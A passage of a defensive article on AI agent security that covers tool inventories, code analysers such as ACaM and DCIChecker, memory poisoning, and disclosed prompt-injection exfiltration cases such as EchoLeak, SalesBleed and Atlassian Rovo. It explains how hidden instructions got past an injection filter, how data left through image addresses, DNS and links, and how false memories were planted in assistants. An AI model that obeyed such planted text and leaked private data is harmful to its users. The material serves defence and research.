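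Finally, the graph lets a defender rate each route. As a simple illustration, the defender could score a route from 1 to 3 on how easily an attacker can plant text, how sensitive the data is and how easily the data can leave, then multiply the three scores. A route from a stranger's email through the customer records to an email that can go to any recipient might score 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A route from a downloaded file through harmless notes to the URL fetcher might score 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. If the user has to approve every email, the first route's exit score might fall to 1 and its total to 9. Like the weights in the older attack-surface metric, these scores are only useful for comparisons.

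In November 2025, the consultancy Thoughtworks called toxic flow analysis promising but at an early stage and placed it in the "Assess" category of its technology survey (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2025).

### When the rules flag almost every useful agent

One objection to all these rules is that they flag nearly every useful agent, so their warnings give owners little help in choosing between agents. People want assistants that read their mail, look up their records and act on what they find, and such an assistant has everything needed for theft and sabotage. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background tasks in which asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

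The results from Wang and colleagues support the objection. Their check flagged 57.2% of 1,520 skills from a public registry when it checked each skill on its own. The remaining 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and it flagged 22.25% of those. A user who picks ten of these individually safe skills at random would expect about ten of the 45 pairs to be flagged.

Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18.2% of these flagged matches were real risks. They drew 200 cases, each a pair of skills matched with one forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each case, then one person reviewed it and could see the models' verdicts before deciding. The researchers weighted the results by how common each combination was. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%, and it relies on that single reviewer's judgment.

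Some false alarms came from poor labels. The labelling program searched for patterns in text as well as code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" could suggest that a skill handled credentials. Other false alarms came from combinations that were too broad. The most common one, reading files and sending data over a network, appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, but only two of the 20 cases sampled for it were valid. Neither this combination nor Wang and colleagues' version of the lethal trifecta requires untrusted content, which they treat as a matter of how an attack is delivered. Kirin flagged far fewer apps partly because its rules were narrower. They covered apps that combined particular kinds of data with the means to collect them unnoticed, rather than every app with private data and internet access.

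*Beyond Maliciousness*, an October 2026 study of skills, compared static analysis, which examines a skill without running it, with observation of the skill in use. It reports that static analysis found risks in 2,631 skills, but observation found risks in only 978 of those. In one category, most of the static findings were possible routes for data to leave, with no data seen moving. The routes could still be dangerous, since an attacker may supply an input that the test did not. Observation also found risks in another 708 skills that static analysis had missed.

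Defenders of the rules can reply that a flag only starts an assessment and that ranking makes a long list manageable, but this depends on how the list is ranked. Wang and colleagues rated their combinations by severity, and the ratings did not identify the matches most likely to be real. Reviewers upheld 15 of the 100 sampled matches rated critical and 21 of the 80 rated high. The samples are small, but they suggest that a checker that blocks every critical match would mostly block harmless combinations. A severity rating for a type of attack does not account for the particular data or route involved.

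Ranking by data sensitivity and route could let the office assistant's owner start with routes from strangers' email to customer records and leave those that expose only harmless notes until later. Twenty of the 40 routes end at the email sender, so requiring approval for outgoing mail would put a check on half of them. The other 20 end at the URL fetcher and need a separate restriction. Low-scoring routes should stay on the list because someone may later add a password to a note that seems harmless now.

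## Reading a tool's effects from its code

The rules for dangerous combinations only work if the labels are right, and a defender who has only the tools' descriptions has to trust those descriptions. The model also relies on them, because it is never shown the code that runs when it makes a call. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP, found that describing a tool as the best option was enough to attract agents more than 70% of the time.

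MCP does not check that a tool's description matches its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that also saves every city the user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may want this data for harmless reasons, such as personalisation, but an analyst who reads only the description has no reason to label the tool "changes state".

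### How often descriptions and code disagree

Two large studies found mismatches in about 10% and 13% of cases, but they counted different things.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, examined 10,240 MCP servers with a program called MCPDiff. The program traces which functions in a server's code call which others, and a language model summarises what each chain of calls does. The model separately extracts the features that the server's README and manifest files advertise. MCPDiff then compares the two and calculates how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covers. Coverage was below 80% for 1,393 servers (13.6%), and below 40% for 314 of those.

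One of them, longport-mcp, connects agents to a trading platform, but its documentation does not mention the functions that place and cancel orders. Another, zerops-mcp, describes its GitHub integration as read-only, yet contains a function that changes user information. These are serious omissions, but the study compared code with documentation for the whole server, and a README can omit a function that the tool's own description explains properly. The 13% is therefore not the chance that any one tool has a misleading description.

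Shi and colleagues counted individual tools. Their program, DCIChecker, collects each tool's main function, the helper functions it calls up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations such as network requests. It prompts a language model to check whether the tool's description and code are consistent, then whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of a question tends to sway a model's answer. If the two answers differ, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons for each.

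DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools from Python servers, or 9.93%. The total includes 2,170 tools with no description, and without them the share is 11.2%. To test the program, the researchers checked 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flags were wrong, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch. If those error rates hold for the whole set, the true share is closer to 13% of tools with descriptions.

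Not all of these mismatches would mislead a defender. In the most common kind, at 35.4%, the description includes features that the code lacks. This usually leads to an unnecessary label or a failed task, but it can be dangerous if the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool required the user to approve each order on an exchange, but its code submitted orders immediately.

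Undeclared side effects are a bigger problem for an inventory, because they lead to missing labels. For example, a tool described as echoing a message also returned a secret key from the server's settings. Based on its description alone, it would have had none of the six labels. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools, which is one in 36 of those with descriptions. This is a minimum, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main fault.

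The mismatches were also concentrated, with about 8% of servers accounting for 60% of them, so finding one is a good reason to check the server's other tools. Existing scanners are not much help in finding mismatches. Snyk's Agent Scan, which was not designed to detect them, raised an alert of at least medium severity for only 50 of 197 confirmed mismatches.

### Two harmless-looking tools that leak a token

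The alternative is to work out the labels from the code. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) present a system that does this for a whole agent at once. They assume that any description may be wrong because of malice, a compromised supplier or an honest failure to update it.

The running example is a small agent with two tools. The first, get_news, returns headlines on a topic. It needs an access token for the news service, which it reads from the computer's settings and keeps in a shared store called STATE, alongside the user's language. The second, sync_prefs, saves the user's preferences by sending everything in STATE to a preferences server. If the agent fetches news and then syncs the preferences, the news token goes to a server that doesn't need it.

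Each function looks reasonable when read alone. The leak can happen without prompt injection, and the model cannot detect it because the token never passes through the model. The amount of harm depends on who can read what the preferences server receives.

ACaM finds the leak in five stages, using both a language model and static analysis.

The first stage turns the code into a graph whose nodes are components and conduits. The components are the agent's control loop, its tools, the helper functions they use and the language model, which has a special node. A conduit is any channel through which data enters or leaves a function, such as a file, a network request, a database or a shared variable. The four conduits in the example are the setting that holds the token, the request to the news service, the request to the preferences server and STATE.

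ACaM then gives each conduit a starting level of PUBLIC, INTERNAL or SECRET. These levels describe data, unlike the six labels in an inventory, which describe tools. The setting NEWS_API_TOKEN is SECRET because its name suggests a credential. The two network requests are PUBLIC because an attacker might control the responses, and STATE is INTERNAL by default. A language model can propose a higher level for any conduit but cannot lower one.

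In the second stage, ACaM creates a list of properties for every component. Nineteen core properties are the same for every agent, so agents can be compared.

| Group | Number | What the properties record | Nearest labels in an inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | Reading and writing secrets, shared state, files and databases; use of cryptography | Reads private data, changes state, stores text for later sessions |
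| External reach | 4 | Network calls, input from outside, starting other programs, running generated code | Sends data out, reads untrusted content, runs code |
| Propagation | 4 | Whether a secret reaches another component, the tool's returned result or an outside destination | None |
| Interaction with the model | 2 | Whether behaviour depends on a user's privileges; whether untrusted data can reach the agent's memory | Reads untrusted content, in part |

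The propagation group adds the most to an ordinary inventory, because two labels can show that a tool reads private data and sends data out, but not whether it sends the private data. A language model also reviews the whole agent and proposes extra properties to check that span several components. In the example, it proposes checking whether a secret travels between the two tools through shared state. The later stages have to determine whether it does.

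In the third stage, ACaM traces data between components, analysing the component that writes to a conduit before those that read from it. When get_news writes the token to STATE, ACaM raises that entry from INTERNAL to SECRET, then records that sync_prefs reads a secret written by get_news. It tracks each entry in STATE separately, so storing the token there does not make the user's language a secret too.

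The theft track follows sensitive data towards the outside, and a separate injection track follows untrusted data towards the model, its memory or shared state. A single scale could not do both jobs because untrusted web text is PUBLIC, the lowest level. If a function joined that text to a password, the result would be SECRET and the record of the text's untrusted origin would be lost. In the example, the token is on the theft track and the news service's reply is on the injection track.

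The fourth stage fills in the properties. Some follow directly from the code. For example, get_news reads a SECRET setting, so its "reads a secret" property is YES. Others depend on what the code is for. A check of the user's role has the same structure as a check of the user's language, but only the role check controls privileges. ACaM first fixes every answer that static analysis can establish, then uses a language model for the rest. It reruns the static analysis after each model call so that the model cannot change a fixed answer.

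Some answers depend on another component. The model judges that sync_prefs is doing its job when it sends out preferences, so the tool leaks a secret only if something else has put one in STATE. ACaM records this as a condition:

may_leak_secret(sync_prefs) = NO, or YES if get_news writes a SECRET value into STATE

The fifth stage resolves the conditions by going through the graph repeatedly, using the answers it already has to settle questions that are still open. Here the condition is true, so sync_prefs may leak a secret, and the question about a secret travelling between the tools also gets a YES. The process must end because a settled answer never changes. Anything still open at the end becomes UNKNOWN.

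A defender can search the finished graph for dangerous routes, as in toxic flow analysis, but with links that come from the code. For example, a search for a path from a secret to an outside destination returns the token's route from the settings through get_news, STATE and sync_prefs to the preferences server. Santra and colleagues suggest that the graph could also be used to generate each component's minimal set of permissions.

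### How well ACaM performs

The researchers collected 43 agents from public code repositories, averaging about six tools each. For the accuracy tests, they took ten of these agents, made 14 altered copies with hidden leaks, and determined the correct core properties of all 24 by hand.

They measured accuracy with macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of reported answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the system finds, and the macro version gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. ACaM scored 0.983 with its language model and 0.934 without it. Language models without static analysis scored 0.814. That last score is higher than a user should expect, because the researchers used the best result from 12 combinations of model and prompt for each agent, and a user would not know in advance which to choose.

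Static analysis alone scored within 0.05 of the full system on 21 of the 24 agents. Adding the language model made a large difference on the other three, raising the score on one of them from 0.428 to 0.983. A defender couldn't easily tell beforehand which agents need the language model, so including it seems worthwhile. The full analysis took 57 seconds and cost $0.77 per agent on average.

A second test measured how well ACaM could reconstruct the hidden leaks in the 14 altered agents. Each leak had seven facts to find, including the secret, the tool that starts the leak, the sequence of function calls and the point where the data leaves. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1. The stronger of two language models scored 0.903, again using its best prompt for each agent, and the best conventional code scanner result was 0.342. The language models usually identified the secret and the exit point but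 missed steps in between. They failed to get the full sequence of calls 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. The researchers planted these leaks themselves, so the test shows that ACaM can find the kinds of leak it was built for, but not how many unknown flaws it misses.

ACaM also searched all 43 agents in their original form. It found 123 critical paths, of which 107 could lead to code execution and 16 to exposed credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code.

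The evidence for the other 1,800 or so findings is weaker. A separate language-model call judged each one from the source code and ACaM's evidence, and it accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates. The high rate could mean that ACaM's search is very accurate or that the verifier accepts too many false findings, and there was no answer key to check against. Indirect prompt injection accounts for 1,692 of the findings, an average of 39 per agent, so, like the broad rules about combinations, the list flags more than an owner can fix.

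For ten critical and high-severity findings, the researchers built working exploits and ran them against their own copies of the agents with made-up data. Six of the exploits ran an attacker's code. In one agent, five separate entry points led to the same unrestricted Python interpreter. In another, a customer-service lookup did not always require the customer to log in, and it returned other people's records in two of four attempts.

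Two of the exploits needed no decision by the model. Both agents load a saved data file in a format that can also carry code. If an attacker has altered the file, the attacker's code runs when the agent starts, before the model does anything. The attacker needs write access to the file, which is hard to get. But a better-behaved model would not prevent the attack, and a list of tools would not reveal the flaw, because the agent loads the file without a tool call.

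Several of the others depend on the model's cooperation. All ten exploits worked on agents running qwen2.5:7b, a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the blunt attempts, but all ten succeeded after the researchers made their prompts subtler. The researchers did not try larger models, so the exploits show that these compromises are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a stronger model.

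### Code that ACaM cannot read

ACaM reads only Python. Shi and colleagues put Python's share of working MCP servers at nearly 40%, so a defender would need another method for most connectors. The static analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) caught both Python servers in a set of deliberately vulnerable examples, but none of the seven JavaScript ones. Most of ACaM's design does not depend on the language, and its developers plan to adapt it to other languages.

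Remote connectors are harder to assess. If a tool sends a request to a company's server, ACaM can read the code that makes the request but not the server code that handles it. To assess the server code, a defender has to rely on outside tests, like those Padilla ran on public servers.

Where ACaM can read the code, it assumes the worst about how the agent will behave. Once any tool's output reaches the model, ACaM treats every tool the model can call as a possible recipient of that output. It also ignores filters meant to make data safe, because whether a filter is adequate depends on where the data goes next. These assumptions produce some false alarms but make ACaM less likely to miss a route.

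If a program builds a file's name while it is running, ACaM cannot tell which file it will open. ACaM rates the contents INTERNAL, because rating every such file SECRET would produce too many false alarms, so it can miss the theft of a password file. It also does not try to analyse deliberately disguised code or code that rewrites itself after installation. When ACaM cannot interpret something, it records UNKNOWN, and a cautious defender should then assume the tool has the effect in question.

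Other facts are missing from the source code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, suggests recording what agents do in representative runs, including which files they open and which network addresses they contact. It suggests using these records to rank the findings from static analysis.

Running a tool can also prove that a flaw is real. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for file tools that an attacker could steer outside their intended folders. Their system places a fake credential in a file that the tool has no legitimate reason to open, then calls the tool with a hostile argument and checks whether the credential appears in the response. It repeats the call in a sandbox that permits only the files the tool needs, and checks that ordinary requests still work there. The researchers confirmed 150 flaws this way.

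One of their cases involves Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code. One tool could add a file from outside the project to the pending changes, and a second could then display that file's contents. The descriptions of both tools were accurate for normal use, but the code did not enforce the limits a reader would assume.

This approach gives firmer evidence than ACaM's, but it covers less. It checks only for exposed files, it works only with servers that run on the tester's machine, and the tester has to find an argument that triggers the flaw. ACaM can examine many kinds of effect and follow data between tools without triggering anything.

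### Agent Audit's faster check of code and settings

ACaM and similar programs are research systems, but a developer may want a scanner that can run after every code change. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that processed 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds. It checks for passwords in the code, excessive privileges, and untrusted input that reaches dangerous operations. It gives more weight to a suspicious operation inside a tool than to the same operation elsewhere, because the model may control the tool's input.

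Agent Audit also reads the configuration files in which users list their MCP servers. It can report that a server has access to too many folders, lacks a login or comes from an unverified source. Configuration can make a safe tool risky, for example when its owner gives a file reader access to the whole disk. ACaM works from source code, so the two tools examine partly different things.

On a test set of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep and Bandit, two general-purpose code scanners, found 10 and 11 respectively, with no false alarms. Agent Audit's developers built the test set. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configurations, which Semgrep does not cover. The result is better evidence that general scanners miss agent-specific problems than that Agent Audit would find 95% of the flaws in an unfamiliar agent.

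Agent Audit's main drawback is that it follows data only within a single function. In the news example, the token enters STATE in one function and leaves it in another, so Agent Audit could not connect the two. ACaM can make such links, as can AgentRaft. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of runaway agents, describes AgentRaft as building graphs of calls across tools to detect excessive data exposure.

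### Tools written to do harm

Most of the flaws described so far could be honest mistakes. Deliberately malicious tools are harder to detect. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing scanners detect them. They used language models to write 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, and inserted the same kinds of code into 5,727 real tools that otherwise kept working normally. For comparison, they scanned 1,147 repositories of real tools that they assumed were harmless.

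VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, missed nearly all of the malicious tools. Six detectors together did better. The researchers counted a tool as detected if any of the six detectors raised an alarm. The table shows some of the results for the small malicious tools.

| What the tool did | Missed by all six detectors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Used stolen credentials | 0 |
| Downloaded a program | 2 |
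| Sent a local file to a remote server | 4 |
| Inserted records into a database | 10 |
| Deleted a local file | 39 |
| Saved the user's data to a local file for later theft | 67 |
| Encrypted local files | 76 |
| Took over the graphics processor | 85 |

The detectors were good at identifying tools that contacted an outside server but much worse at identifying several kinds of harm that stay on the user's machine, perhaps because legitimate tools also delete, save and encrypt files.

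The combined detectors caught more, but they also flagged 753 of the 1,147 harmless repositories, or 66%. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.814 for the combination. About 86% of the test items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher, at about 0.86. Real marketplaces contain far fewer malicious tools. If one tool in 100 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about one in 74 flagged tools would be malicious.

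The researchers recommend comparing a tool's code with its description. For example, deleting a file is normal for a tool that offers to delete files but suspicious for one that offers a weather forecast. DCIChecker makes this kind of comparison, and ACaM's properties could support a more detailed one, but neither study tested its system on the MalTool collection. A tool author who expects such a check can also write a description vague enough to cover almost anything.

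The defender can label a tool in the inventory without judging its author's intentions, because a tool that can delete files needs the label "changes state" whether or not its author is honest. But a malicious author could hide the deletion well enough for the analysis to miss it, so the defender should not remove a label from an untrusted author's tool just because the analysis found nothing.

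## Shells, browsers, memory and channels that the list leaves out

A shell tool passes the model's command to the operating system and returns the output, so what it allows depends almost entirely on the machine around it, and a defender learns little from its code. Other parts of an agent also create exposure that a list of tools can miss. A browser comes with the user's logins, a memory carries text from one session into the next, and the window that displays the agent's replies can send data out even though it is not a tool.

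### What a shell can reach

A shell gets all six labels by default, because the programs it runs can do everything the labels describe. Even when a shell is the agent's only tool, theft, sabotage, code execution and planted instructions are all possible.

This result is too coarse to be much use. Suppose two agents have shell tools with the same name, description and code. One runs in a temporary container, an isolated environment that the host deletes after the task. The container holds a copy of one open-source project and has no passwords or network connection, so an attacker who controls the agent can ruin the copy but has little to steal and no way to send it out. The other agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account. It can read the keys to the company's servers and the files where other programs store passwords, and it can connect to the company's internal network.

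To label a shell properly, the defender has to list the files its account can open, the credentials in those files, the network addresses it can contact, and anything that survives the session. The defender also has to check what each credential gives access to, because a key on a laptop may open a cloud account that holds more keys.

A shell can also let an agent bypass the limits on its other tools. The owner of the office assistant in the sample inventory could restrict its email sender to three colleagues and remove the label "sends data out". But if the mail connector runs on the same machine as the shell and keeps its password in a settings file, the assistant can read the password and email anyone without using the email tool. Adding a shell is therefore a reason to recheck every other row of the inventory.

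### Why lists of permitted commands often fail

Owners often try to limit a shell by allowing only certain commands by name, such as those that list files, search them and run tests. This prevents some accidents, but a command's name is a poor guide to what it can do.

Many ordinary programs exist to run other programs. A test runner executes whatever code is in the test files, a build tool follows steps written in a project file, and a package installer may run a script by the package's author. If an agent can edit files and run tests, it can write any program as a test and run it, because the filter checks only the test command, which is permitted.

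A common file-search program has options that delete the files it finds or start another program for each one, and a developer who approved it for searching may not know this. Shells also let users join several commands on one line, so a filter that checks only the first word misses the rest.

A list of allowed programs works better if it fixes their arguments as well as their names, and leaves out programs that run code from files the agent can change. These restrictions may prevent a coding agent from doing its job. In most cases the defender should keep the label "runs code" and limit the damage through the operating system, for instance with a sandbox.

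### Browsers with the user's logins

When a user logs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user to the site. The browser sends the cookie with each request to that site, whether the user or an agent prompted the request. An agent that controls the user's everyday browser can therefore read and act on every site where the user is logged in.

The inventory may list a single tool for opening pages, but if the browser is logged in to the user's accounts, the agent might have access to their mail, bank and payroll records. Many employers also use single sign-on, where one login opens dozens of applications, including some the user has forgotten about. The agent's reach grows whenever the user logs in somewhere new, even if the agent itself stays the same.

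Other browser extensions can also be part of an agent's attack surface. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Claude for Chrome starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real, so another extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This happened silently if the user had switched on a mode in which Claude acts without asking. Manifold said it told Anthropic in May and that the flaw still worked eight releases later. An inventory of Claude's tools would not include the other extension that an attacker would use.

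An owner can avoid much of this by giving the agent a separate browser profile and logging in only to the sites it needs. The tool's row should then list those sites.

### Memory as a link between sessions

An agent's memory may also be missing from the list of tools. In some assistants the model saves notes with a memory tool, but in others a separate program reads each conversation and decides what to keep, so the model never calls a memory tool.

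*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes the process with two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t. The function U updates the memory from τₜ, the record of session t, which includes everything the tools returned. When the user makes a request xₜ, the function ρ retrieves relevant memories, cₜ, from earlier sessions. If the agent reads a hostile web page in session 1, the page's text becomes part of τ₁ and can enter M₁. ρ can then retrieve that text in session 2, when the page is no longer in the prompt.

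Shared memory can combine labels from different sessions. Suppose an agent with an empty memory spends Monday reading websites, with no access to private data. On Tuesday it can query customer records and send email, but it reads nothing that outsiders wrote. Neither session alone has the full lethal trifecta. But if the two share a memory, a website can plant a false note on Monday saying that the user always wants customer lists copied to a certain address, and the agent may follow it on Tuesday.

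When checking a session, the defender should add whichever of the labels "reads untrusted content" and "reads private data" applied to any earlier session whose memories it can retrieve. The label "sends data out" doesn't carry over, because a session can use only its own outbound channels. For example, web access on Monday doesn't let an agent leak what it reads on Tuesday, but a later session with web access and Tuesday's notes could leak them.

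*PerMIT* (2026), which proposes protections for agent memory, calls the defining risk "temporal" and concludes that defences limited to a single turn are insufficient. Removing memory is unattractive because, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found, saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks, though it also gives attackers more opportunities.

### A test of memory poisoning

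Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an attack works in *Hidden in Memory*. The attacker controls only a document that the assistant reads, containing text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The attacker cannot see the user's memory or edit it directly, and is absent from later conversations.

The researchers paired documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were meant to change what the assistant said or believed, and 200 were meant to change what an agent did. They tested six models from spring 2026 and measured three steps separately: whether the system saved the memory, whether it retrieved the memory in a new session, and whether the model then acted on it. Another language model judged the first and last steps. To test the last two steps fairly, the researchers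 gave every model the same number of planted memories, regardless of how many it had saved.

The table shows the results for memories aimed at an agent's actions. The last two columns are for later requests on a related topic.

| Model | Saved by the model's own tool | Saved by a separate memory program | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
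| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

An attack has to pass all three steps. For DeepSeek with a separate memory program, multiplying the rates gives 0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 63%. The researchers' own combined success rates ranged from 3% to 66% across the models, but were 5% or less for unrelated requests. The system retrieved the memory for only 13–18% of those requests, and the models acted on the retrieved memory only 6–17% of the time.

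The models differ most in whether they save the false memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved one, but it acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved. Saving is therefore the best point to defend, though the defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tried there had mixed results. Optimised warnings in the system prompt cut Kimi's saving rate for memories about behaviour to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warnings raised it to 64.6%. The same warnings remained effective on Claude and Gemini. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a study of the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code, also found that a prompt-level defence greatly reduced the writing of bad memories but helped little once they were stored.

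Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 of 25 worked on each. This confirms that real products can save such memories, but it doesn't show the usual rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had patched CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws that included memory poisoning.

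### Exits without a tool call

A list of tools covers what the model can call, but data can also leave when another program processes the text the model writes.

Images are the best-known case. Chat windows usually turn formatting marks in a reply into headings, links and images. If the reply refers to an image on a website, the user's browser requests it as soon as the reply appears. The image's address can carry private data to the website's log, just as a URL fetcher's requests can. The user may see only a broken image. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, traces the technique to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing assistant.

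An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but someone normally has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant put private data into a link as invisible characters. Link previews can remove the need for a click, because many messaging programs fetch the linked page to show its title. An agent that posts the link in a chat may therefore trigger a request before anyone reads the message.

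Data can also leave through the Domain Name System (DNS), a less obvious channel. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address, and that query can travel to a server run by the domain's owner. The name in the query can contain data, and a firewall that blocks the connection to the website does not keep that data from leaving if the lookup has already gone out.

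An agent's conversation logs can also leak data, sometimes days later, when a developer opens them in a viewer that loads images, even if the original application did not. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* lists the viewer for OpenAI's API logs among several products where PromptArmor has shown data theft through images.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal this data by sending an employee one email, an attack they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

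The email first had to pass a filter trained to detect prompt injection. The researchers wrote the email's instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the filter let it through. They also needed Copilot to retrieve the email later, so they divided it into sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as leave and induction. When the employee asked Copilot about one of these subjects, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents, even if the employee had never opened it.

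The instructions then led the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. Microsoft had two protections against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it missed one alternative way of writing them. The Copilot page also let the browser load images only from a list of approved domains, nearly all of them Microsoft's own. One of these domains hosted a Teams service that fetched any address on request, and so passed the data to the researchers' server. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, but the employee had to accept an invitation for it to work. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source.

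A tool inventory for Copilot could have listed only ways to read company data. It would have had labels for untrusted content and private data but none for sending data out, so the rule for reachable outcomes would have excluded theft. But data left through the page that displayed the answer. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack, so a customer with a better inventory would have understood the risk but could not have removed it while still using the product.

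Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives Microsoft's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database's as 7.5. Ravia proposed a new term for attacks in which external text makes a model use internal data, but Willison thought the pattern was old and didn't need a new term.

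In December 2026, after the fix, the same team (now Cato AI Labs) disclosed three more ways to extract data from Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click attacks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. A sandbox's documented block on outbound traffic failed. Microsoft patched all three flaws between September and November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks using them. Defenders who rely on a vendor's stated block should test it where possible.

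### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a contact form on a public website and saves each submission as a record of a potential customer. Anyone can fill in the form, and the submission goes into the same system as the company's accounts and sales.

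In September 2026, Zenity's research team disclosed SalesBleed, an attack on this arrangement. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker submitted a form with hidden instructions. When an agent later processed the new record in the course of normal work, it followed the instructions, looked up other companies' names and deal sizes, and produced output that leaked them through DNS. The attacker never logged in to Salesforce, and no employee clicked on anything.

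The agent's Query Records tool alone supplied two parts of the trifecta, because it could return both a form submitted by a stranger and confidential sales data. A defender who thought of the database as the company's own records would have missed the untrusted content. Zenity's demonstration extracted only names and deal sizes, but the researchers note that it could have requested anything the tool could reach.

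The missing part was a way to send data out, and Salesforce already had a control for that. A year earlier, The Hacker News (2025) had reported ForcedLeak, another theft from Agentforce through Web-to-Lead, and Salesforce responded by restricting agents' output to a list of trusted web addresses. SalesBleed got around this restriction, and Salesforce fixed the gap on August 18, 2026, after Zenity's report in June. Both fixes addressed where agents could send data, but the public form still puts strangers' text beside private records, so another gap in the restriction could allow the same theft again.

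### Atlassian Rovo and the web search setting

Rovo is an agent for Atlassian's workplace products, including Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which holds documents. An administrator can turn off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation, but PromptArmor reported in August 2026 that the agent could still reach outside websites with search turned off.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploads a guide to organising tickets that they found online and asks Rovo to apply it. The file contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence for the task, adds what it finds to the address of the attacker's website, and opens that address. The website records the request, including the tickets and document contents. Rovo never asks for approval. A user who returns to the chat later sees the suggested ticket changes and no trace of the theft.

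The web search setting turned off searching but left the agent the separate tool for opening search results. That tool would open any address, including one the model made up. The attack did not need a search because the uploaded file supplied the untrusted content.

Unlike EchoLeak, this attack used an exit that a correct list of tools would contain. A list built from the administrator's settings page could be wrong, because one switch there can cover only some of the tools its name suggests. After changing a setting, the defender should retrieve the tools again and check which ones are gone. That check alone would not have been enough for Rovo, because PromptArmor found that it also displayed images from URLs in its replies.

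PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaws on May 23. Atlassian opened a case but sent no further response in more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its report.

### Four additions to the inventory

The rule for reachable outcomes can cover all of these cases if the inventory has rows for the agent's surroundings as well as its tools. If T is the set of tools and E is the set of extra rows, an outcome o is reachable when:

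R(o) ⊆ L(T ∪ E)

The extra rows fall into four groups.

| Addition | What to record | Labels it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Display surface | Every place where the agent's text appears, and whether it loads images or previews links | Sends data out |
| Network egress | Addresses and DNS lookups that the agent's machine, the provider's servers and the connectors can reach | Sends data out |
| Credentials within reach | Passwords, keys and logged-in sites that the agent's account can use | Reads private data, changes state, sends data out |
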